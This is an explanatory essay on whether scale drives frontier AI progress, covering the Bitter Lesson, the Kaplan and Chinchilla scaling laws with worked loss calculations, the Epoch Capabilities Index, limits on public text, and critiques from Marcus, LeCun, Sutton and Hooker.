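# Is scale enough? What drives frontier AI progress, and whether data explains the differences between labs

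## What the scaling claim says and what it competes with

The scaling hypothesis is the view that artificial intelligence advances mainly because developers build larger models and train them on more data with more computing power, and that continuing to do so will eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Supporters and critics both shorten it to "scale is all you need". The two competing explanations are better methods, meaning new model designs and new ways of training, and better data, some of which may be available to only one company. People often treat the question of what has driven progress at the frontier, among the most capable models of the day, as the same question as why one lab's models rank above another's. The choice of explanation matters to both.

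### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, where tokens are words or word fragments. After predicting, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the true next token. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the true next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For pretraining, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

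A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers work on this in post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after pretraining. They may fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. People can rate the model's answers, or a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the code the model wrote. An RL environment consists of a task, a setting to act in and an automatic grader. Post-training produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

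### Where the claim came from

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known historical argument for scale in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the compute available to them were fixed. On that assumption, one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what humans know about the problem. This helps at first, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. By then the built-in knowledge may be a hindrance, because it complicates the system and makes it harder to scale.

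The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they dismissed the result as "brute force". Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that searched but also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical systems that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later went further in the same direction, using even less human knowledge and learning from huge training sets.

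These cases support a narrower claim than the slogan. Sutton contrasts methods that keep improving as compute grows with methods that stop improving. He does not contrast compute with ideas, since search and learning are also methods that people had to invent. The cases are also a selection of prominent successes. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Sutton "only half right" because he considered him nearly correct about the past but unreliable as a guide to the future. Marcus pointed out that web browsers, spreadsheets and almost all other software still depend on hand-engineered knowledge, and that one strategy's success on some problems does not guarantee success on the rest.

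The essayist Gwern Branwen applied the argument to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Branwen's "strong" version holds that once researchers have a network design that scales and applies fairly uniformly to different problems, they can simply train ever larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. In the "weak" version, which the essay attributes to the British lab DeepMind, compute matters but researchers must still discover the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if copying a brain module by module.

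Branwen explains why predicting text could lead to something like intelligence by describing what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of English. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every few letters, it needs about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers the loss to 3 or 4, associations between words to a little under 3, and word order to about 2, where sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, samples sound human for a few sentences at a time. People who do the same task reach about 0.7. The hardest things to learn lie in the remaining gap. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss, and losing track of who in a story is dead adds far less. To remove the last errors, a model would need to get causes, intentions and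 facts right.

Branwen had never found this reasoning convincing by itself. It makes a good case that a sufficiently accurate predictor would have to be intelligent, but doesn't show that any practical amount of training would produce one. The subtle lessons might require more text than exists, or a network many orders of magnitude too large to build. GPT-3 moved Branwen because it was evidence of what practical training could achieve. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and a design that Branwen considered obsolete. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

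In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then a lead researcher at DeepMind, made the view notorious when he wrote on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to a journalist who had denied that DeepMind's new system, Gato, was a step towards AGI. Gato could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. The next sentence of his thread, which is quoted less often, was reprinted with the rest in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* (2022). It listed the work that remained: making models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient with compute, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". De Freitas thus counted memory research and new data as scaling, a definition so broad that almost any improvement would confirm the claim. Marcus later described a narrower version, "scaling maximalism", which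 holds that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental innovation. This version is more useful to examine because it could turn out to be false.

### Four claims in one slogan

"Scale is all you need" conflates four claims: that general methods that use compute beat hand-coded knowledge, that loss falls predictably as scale grows, that scaling present methods is enough to reach AGI, and that scale explains which lab leads. Each claim needs its own evidence, and people have accepted one while doubting the next.

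Branwen had found the case for general methods more plausible every year since 2010, but before GPT-3 did not expect the improvement to stay predictable. Results from several large models at other labs seemed to show performance starting to fall below the trend, and Branwen thought that by about 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size and performed as OpenAI's scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller models, had predicted.

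Predictable improvement does not by itself imply general intelligence. In early 2026, the economics site Econlib published a rereading of Sutton whose author concluded that scaling works but is not enough on its own. The essay draws on a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which average quality rises roughly linearly with scale but errors persist in places users cannot foresee. Gans models the quality of answers rather than loss, but the same reasoning applies to loss, since a smooth average can hide failures that never go away. Sutton has also since criticised language models, though he still stands by the bitter lesson.

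Branwen believed that scaling could lead to AGI, but did not think that scale explained OpenAI's lead in 2020. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had already built. Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff, but in Branwen's judgement they did not believe that a bet on size would succeed. On this account, compute was necessary for GPT-3, but OpenAI built it first because its research strategy was different.

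The claim about AGI is also hard to assess because the term has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a six-level scale the same year, which starts with no AI, followed by "Emerging" AGI, and ends with "Superhuman". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Below, AGI means roughly what it does in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026):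 human-level general capability, close to being able to do most people's jobs as well as they typically do them.

### Compute, methods and data

On the compute account, models improve because labs use more FLOP in training, and the lab that can use the most leads. On the methods account, models improve through discoveries such as the Transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM in language modelling, and a lab leads because it knows techniques that others do not. On the data account, models improve through better-filtered text, synthetic text from other models, and RL environments, and a lab leads because it has material that others cannot obtain.

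Researchers usually measure compute directly and put everything else into a second category. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the convention. The compute efficiency gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Multiplying the two gives a model's effective compute:

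effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

With a gain of 4, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run performs as well as a 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run under the old recipe. Software progress is how these gains accumulate over time. Much of the literature calls it "algorithmic progress", which the essay's author considers misleading because better data may account for most of it.

Under this convention, data can count as either scale or software progress. Adding tokens raises training compute, so it counts as scale. If the developers of the example model above double its 10 trillion tokens, its compute doubles to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they keep to 10 trillion tokens but choose better ones, compute stays at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and any improvement counts as software progress, just as it would with a new network design. Someone who knows only a model's compute, release date and scores cannot tell whether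 an improvement came from better data or a new design.

Methods also depend on data and scale. Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks is a method, but it doesn't work without the tasks and graders, so a lab that adopts it also has to acquire new data. Some methods are useful only at sufficient scale. Epoch AI's essay suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and it reports experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as compute grew. A rise in performance can therefore depend on both an invention and the compute that made it worthwhile, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

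Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes these explanations even harder to separate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT on about 3% of BERT's training compute. It needed less compute because it used BERT's outputs as training data, but those outputs depended on the compute already used to train BERT. The usual calculation includes only the smaller model's compute, so the contribution of the larger model's compute is counted as software progress.

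Comparing labs is harder than following a trend. Outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a commercial model. The Epoch AI essay also concedes that an earlier statistical model of software progress assumed equal software quality at every lab on any given date, "which is clearly false". Such an assumption distorts estimates of the trend and leaves out any differences in software quality between labs.

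### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

All of these comparisons need a measure of performance. One such measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming jobs with tests that the code must pass. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A test hard enough to separate today's models would have given every model of 2020 a score near zero.

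Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many benchmarks into one scale, using an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should achieve on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

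Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the programming benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from a large table of results, in which the models and benchmarks overlap enough to link old tests to new ones.

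The index's zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Rankings are uncertain when scores are close. For example, the same bulletin gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

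The index uses only benchmark results, not compute, release date or developer, so researchers can test how well each of those factors predicts the score. But flaws in the benchmark results also affect the index. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. That would make the index understate the gap between open and closed models.

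A single overall score also doesn't show which subjects each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject when Astra had the highest overall score. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Total training compute is one quantity per model, so it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI led in one subject and Anthropic in the other. The difference might come from how each lab divided its compute between subjects, or from its methods or data.

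## What scaling laws predict, and where data enters them

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. Researchers fit it to many cheap training runs, then use it to plan a run too expensive to repeat. Two such laws shaped the field, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. In both, loss falls smoothly with scale, but they led developers to very different decisions about how much text to train on.

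### OpenAI's law and the race for size

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and the team measured loss on pages held back from the same collection.

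Loss followed a power law, so each doubling of scale multiplied the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied loss by 0.95 when data and compute were plentiful. Ten times the compute, allocated optimally, lowered loss by about 11%. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect. This is good evidence that size matters more than fine details of design, at least among Transformers.

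Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. In their fit, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out an apparent contradiction, because Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. But that comparison concerns models that have learned all they can from a limited dataset. A developer with a fixed compute budget and plenty of text can stop training much earlier. Larger models reached any given loss with fewer tokens, so stopping a large model early looked better than training a small one to the end.

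Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

### How Chinchilla changed the advice

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question at DeepMind with larger models and more data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At each budget, loss was lowest at one model size and higher for smaller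 or larger models. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below OpenAI's 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer following the OpenAI paper would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind's results imply that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

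Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far the algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually until the planned end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if they had trained a shorter run with its own schedule. This tilted the fitted trend towards larger models. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

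DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the way it split text into tokens, and it had only these two runs at full scale. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

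Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, so its whole advantage over Gopher counts as software progress, even though the main change was training on more than four times as much text.

### A worked example

The DeepMind formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

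For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

For Gopher, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower the size term by 0.031 compared with Chinchilla, but its smaller dataset raises the data term by 0.088.

If a developer had ten times Chinchilla's compute, using all of the increase for parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.045, and using it all for tokens would lower it by about 0.078. Returns diminish, so a further tenfold increase in tokens, from 14 to 140 trillion, would lower the predicted loss by only 0.041.

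The apparent advantage of data in this example comes largely from a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results by reading the colours of the dots in one of its charts, and fitted the formula again. The published constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, yet DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with its other two methods. The DeepMind authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed constants had made the fit worse. The new estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97 and change the value of extra data considerably:

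| Use of ten times Chinchilla's compute | Fall in loss, published constants | Fall in loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Ten times the tokens | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| About 3.2 times each | 0.072 | 0.053 |

The published constants imply that putting everything into tokens beats an even split, which contradicts the paper's own advice. An even split is better under the corrected constants, and neither parameters nor tokens is clearly more valuable. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the best ratio is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit at that scale.

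Developers also have reasons to depart from the best ratio. A smaller model costs less every time someone uses it, so it can be worth training one for longer than the law recommends. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The blog post *Scaling laws* notes that the formula starts to fail in such cases because it treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data as independent. *Skaling* (2026) revises the formula to let them interact. On one full set of training runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds and to larger datasets by more than half, but it barely improved the most distant extrapolations.

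### Data quality has no symbol in the formula

D counts tokens without regard to what they contain, so a trillion tokens of textbooks and a trillion tokens of spam have the same D. Researchers fit the formula to one particular mixture of text, and the quality of that text affects only the constants. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) states that clear laws exist only for models trained on varying amounts of the same kind of data, with loss measured on that same kind. The industry kept using the word "scaling" as its attention moved from parameters to better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, where those laws do not apply.

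Some findings carry over from one kind of text to another. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss was higher on books and Wikipedia than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, so a model that improved on one also improved on the others. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on a different web collection and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow together.

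Data quality may still change the best split between parameters and tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that developers with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the text was good, but did not test this. Real training sets also mix web pages, code, books and mathematics, and there is no settled theory of how the scaling laws for each combine.

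The formula therefore cannot show how much of a gap between two labs' models comes from their training text. Measuring this requires experiments that change the data and hold the rest of the training recipe fixed.

### From loss to useful ability

Lower loss does not guarantee a more useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved as scaling laws predicted.

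A benchmark score can be much harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined multiple-choice tests, where a model scores a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct option from 20% to 35%, while one wrong option stays at 40%. The model has improved but still scores zero on that question, and a small further improvement could earn the full point. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the score stays flat and then jumps.

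*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing results on how task performance changes with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made this gap part of a wider case against relying on scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks really change at a particular level of compute. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and that many abilities improve irregularly with scale. Hooker describes results on actual tasks as "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in the commentary *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). Hooker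 also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having about 4.5% as many parameters.

Small models that outperform larger ones are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they first appear, because training a small model can still take a lot of compute. Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which had over twenty times as many parameters. The Chinchilla results partly predict its success. But when a small model outperforms a larger one that also used more compute, something other than compute must explain the difference. Hooker credits techniques such as instruction tuning, distillation and preference training, which add little compute.

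Other researchers have responded by trying to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models, most of them open-weight. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, rather than a typical model's score. This boundary follows an S-shaped curve, rising with compute and then leveling off. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

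Boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary at the same compute. Models with only pretraining were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests, but well below it in mathematics and instruction following, where post-training made more difference.

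This answers part of Hooker's objection, since compute does help predict what developers can achieve on several tests. The gain is modest, however. Across the six benchmarks, the average error on newer models was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a method that ignored compute. The boundary also describes only the best results anyone obtained. Many models with the same compute fall below it, and the method does not explain why only some developers reach it.

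Average loss also leaves out information that would help predict task scores. Two models can have the same average loss but make their errors on different text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast scores on 66 tasks. Its forecasts were on average 39% better than those of standard S-shaped formulas, and also better than those of similar networks given only the average loss.

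### The limited stock of public text

The Chinchilla results made the supply of text more important. DeepMind estimated that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of the total stock of useful public text.

In Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text. Fox News reported in 2024 that one reason for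 the later date was that developers had learned to make better use of the text they had and to train on it more than once.

The forecast depends on training sets growing much faster than the supply of text. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the data used for training was growing by 200%, or tripling. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and at that rate a training set of that size would reach 300 trillion in under three years.

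New sources may add fewer tokens than their size suggests. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, game footage or still images. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that transcribing all of it would yield far fewer than 15 trillion tokens, even before removing duplicates and low-quality material.

In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, spoke of "peak data". The phrase describes the supply of new human text, which can run short while models continue to improve in other ways. The same year he told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which reprinted those remarks, called it premature to declare scaling dead.

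Training on 300 trillion fresh tokens would reduce the data term in the loss formula to about 0.036 with DeepMind's published constants, or 0.011 with the corrected ones. Any further text of the same kind could lower average loss by at most that amount. These figures are only rough, because they extend the formula to 600 times the largest dataset in DeepMind's experiments. Even a small fall in loss may matter a great deal, as Branwen argued.

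Training can continue on repeated text when new text runs short, but a repeated token is worth less than a new one. DeepMind's formula does not account for this, because none of the runs used to fit it went through the whole dataset even once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the formula with a version by Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated tokens. On most of the datasets, the discounted version was more accurate at predicting runs with more data than those used for fitting. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, it reduced the error from 0.109 to 0.069.

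Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, is another option. In an undated comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, a member of Epoch AI described a "soft consensus" within the organization that generated text and more efficient learning would probably make up for limits on data. The member added that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research.

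The case for synthetic data is strongest where something outside the model can check its output. A Go program can generate useful training games by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, thought in 2024 that the same approach might work for writing code, which a computer can run and test. They expected tasks suited to this kind of training to be the exception, and did not expect indefinite improvement in open-ended work such as translation. Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks uses the same principle, in that the model trains on its own attempts, which take compute to generate.

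## Whether scaling is enough for general intelligence

Scaling laws predict loss, and none of them predicts AGI. People who expect scale to produce AGI rely on a further argument about what a model must learn in order to predict text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, set out the case for and against it as a dialogue between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer's argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

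1. To predict human text well, a model has to represent whatever produced the text, including physical events, people's intentions and chains of reasoning.
2. Loss keeps falling as developers add parameters, data and compute.
3. Abilities have improved as loss has fallen.
4. Developers can get enough compute and data to continue until the loss is low enough.
5. Enough scale will therefore produce general ability.

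The believer has some evidence for each premise. Predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution. Models trained on code also reason better in ordinary language. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, and scores on broad benchmarks such as MMLU rose with scale. The believer estimates that a model 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4 would cost less than 1% of world GDP, whereas Britain invested 7% of its GDP in railways in 1847.

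The sceptic mainly doubts that developers can get enough data and compute. Extrapolating the loss curves suggested that a model able to write a scientific paper reliably would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times more than the largest models of 2023. It would also need about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The believer expects models to generate the missing data. The sceptic replies that, unlike in Go, no rules determine which new ideas succeed.

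Branwen also noticed a gap between a perfect predictor of text and the imperfect ones that developers can build. Much of the dispute is about what those imperfect models learn.

### What a model learns by predicting text

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that predicting text gives large language models (LLMs) an adequate understanding of the world. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. LeCun wants systems with a world model, an internal representation that lets them predict the results of actions. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next and ignores unimportant detail, while a language model predicts every token. A robot using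 one such system, V-JEPA 2, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command.

The usual reply is that a world model can form inside a text predictor. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and the model used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, models learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but the map researchers recovered from them contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. A wrong map can still give the right directions on familiar routes, so the models could predict well without learning the real one. The two experiments suggest that text prediction can produce a world model but does not guarantee an accurate one.

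Sutton's objection is more surprising, because supporters of scaling so often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to mimic people, who have models of the world, and so learn what a person would say but not what would happen. He thinks learning needs a goal and a way to tell whether an action was right. An animal or a game-playing program acts, sees the result and adjusts. In ordinary use, a language model gets no such correction, and its parameters stay the same even when it is wrong.

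Sutton therefore sees imitation of human text as only partly in line with the bitter lesson. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in human knowledge, which is in finite supply. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as self-taught game programs overtook those built on expert advice. A developer could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but Sutton said that in practice researchers who start that way become attached to human knowledge and lose to those who don't.

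Patel disputed several of these steps, arguing that during training a model does predict what comes next and adjust to the actual result. Imitation also gives the model a starting point from which it solves some hard problems by chance, and without those successes reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. In a follow-up episode, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) tried to restate Sutton's position in its strongest form. StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, quotes Patel comparing human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

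Whether to start from human text is still an open question. Developers have built general models that way, while the best-known systems that learned purely from experience were specialists. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, had to learn each game separately. Sutton answered that DeepMind had never tried to build one agent for all the games. That is fair, but supporters of learning purely from experience still have no general system to cite as evidence.

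In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton later called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He also extended the criticism to synthetic data, which he called "a big mistake" because any simulated world is far simpler than the real one. Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. He said experts would first have to work out which data to generate, so human knowledge would still limit what the drone could learn. The interviewer countered that self-driving car companies had successfully trained in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match the road.

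### Reliability and what benchmarks measure

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, disputes the premises about falling loss and rising ability by repeating two points from a 2022 essay. The first is that scaling laws are observations about past models, like Moore's law for chip production, and might stop holding at any time. The second is that they measure success at predicting words, not the "genuine comprehension" that Marcus thinks AI needs. On this view, a model could keep improving on both loss and benchmarks without becoming reliable.

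As evidence, Marcus cites Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The model made up a significant earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not correctly label the parts of a bicycle. Marcus also predicted that "reasoning" models would improve mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can produce large amounts of verified training data, and would do much worse in open-ended situations.

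Patel's believer answers the comparison with Moore's law by pointing out that, for decades, engineers kept finding ways around obstacles that seemed likely to end the trend. The lack of a theory guaranteeing a trend is not evidence that it is about to end. The examples from Grok 3 are also weak evidence about scaling, because a few striking mistakes do not show whether the error rate fell from one model to the next.

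Marcus's argument about reliability is stronger. In Gans's model, scale improves average quality but leaves errors that users cannot foresee. As Econlib explains, users tend to need help most where a model's knowledge has gaps, so they run into its mistakes more often than its overall score would imply. A legal assistant that handles 95% of contract reviews very well may still get a routine clause confidently wrong, and a law firm cannot tell in advance which clause.

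### Learning from little experience

A related objection is that models generalise poorly, meaning what they learn in one situation carries over badly to others. If so, improvement on tested tasks is weak evidence of improvement on untested ones. Sutskever, who did much to establish scaling, believes that models generalise far worse than people. As quoted in the publication Transformer, he divides the field's recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now a return to research, "just with big computers".

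People need far less practice than machines to learn to drive. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, and many then drive for years without an accident. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still sometimes drives in circles. Because Waymo's system is not a language model, the comparison suggests that the weakness is general to current machine learning rather than specific to learning from text.

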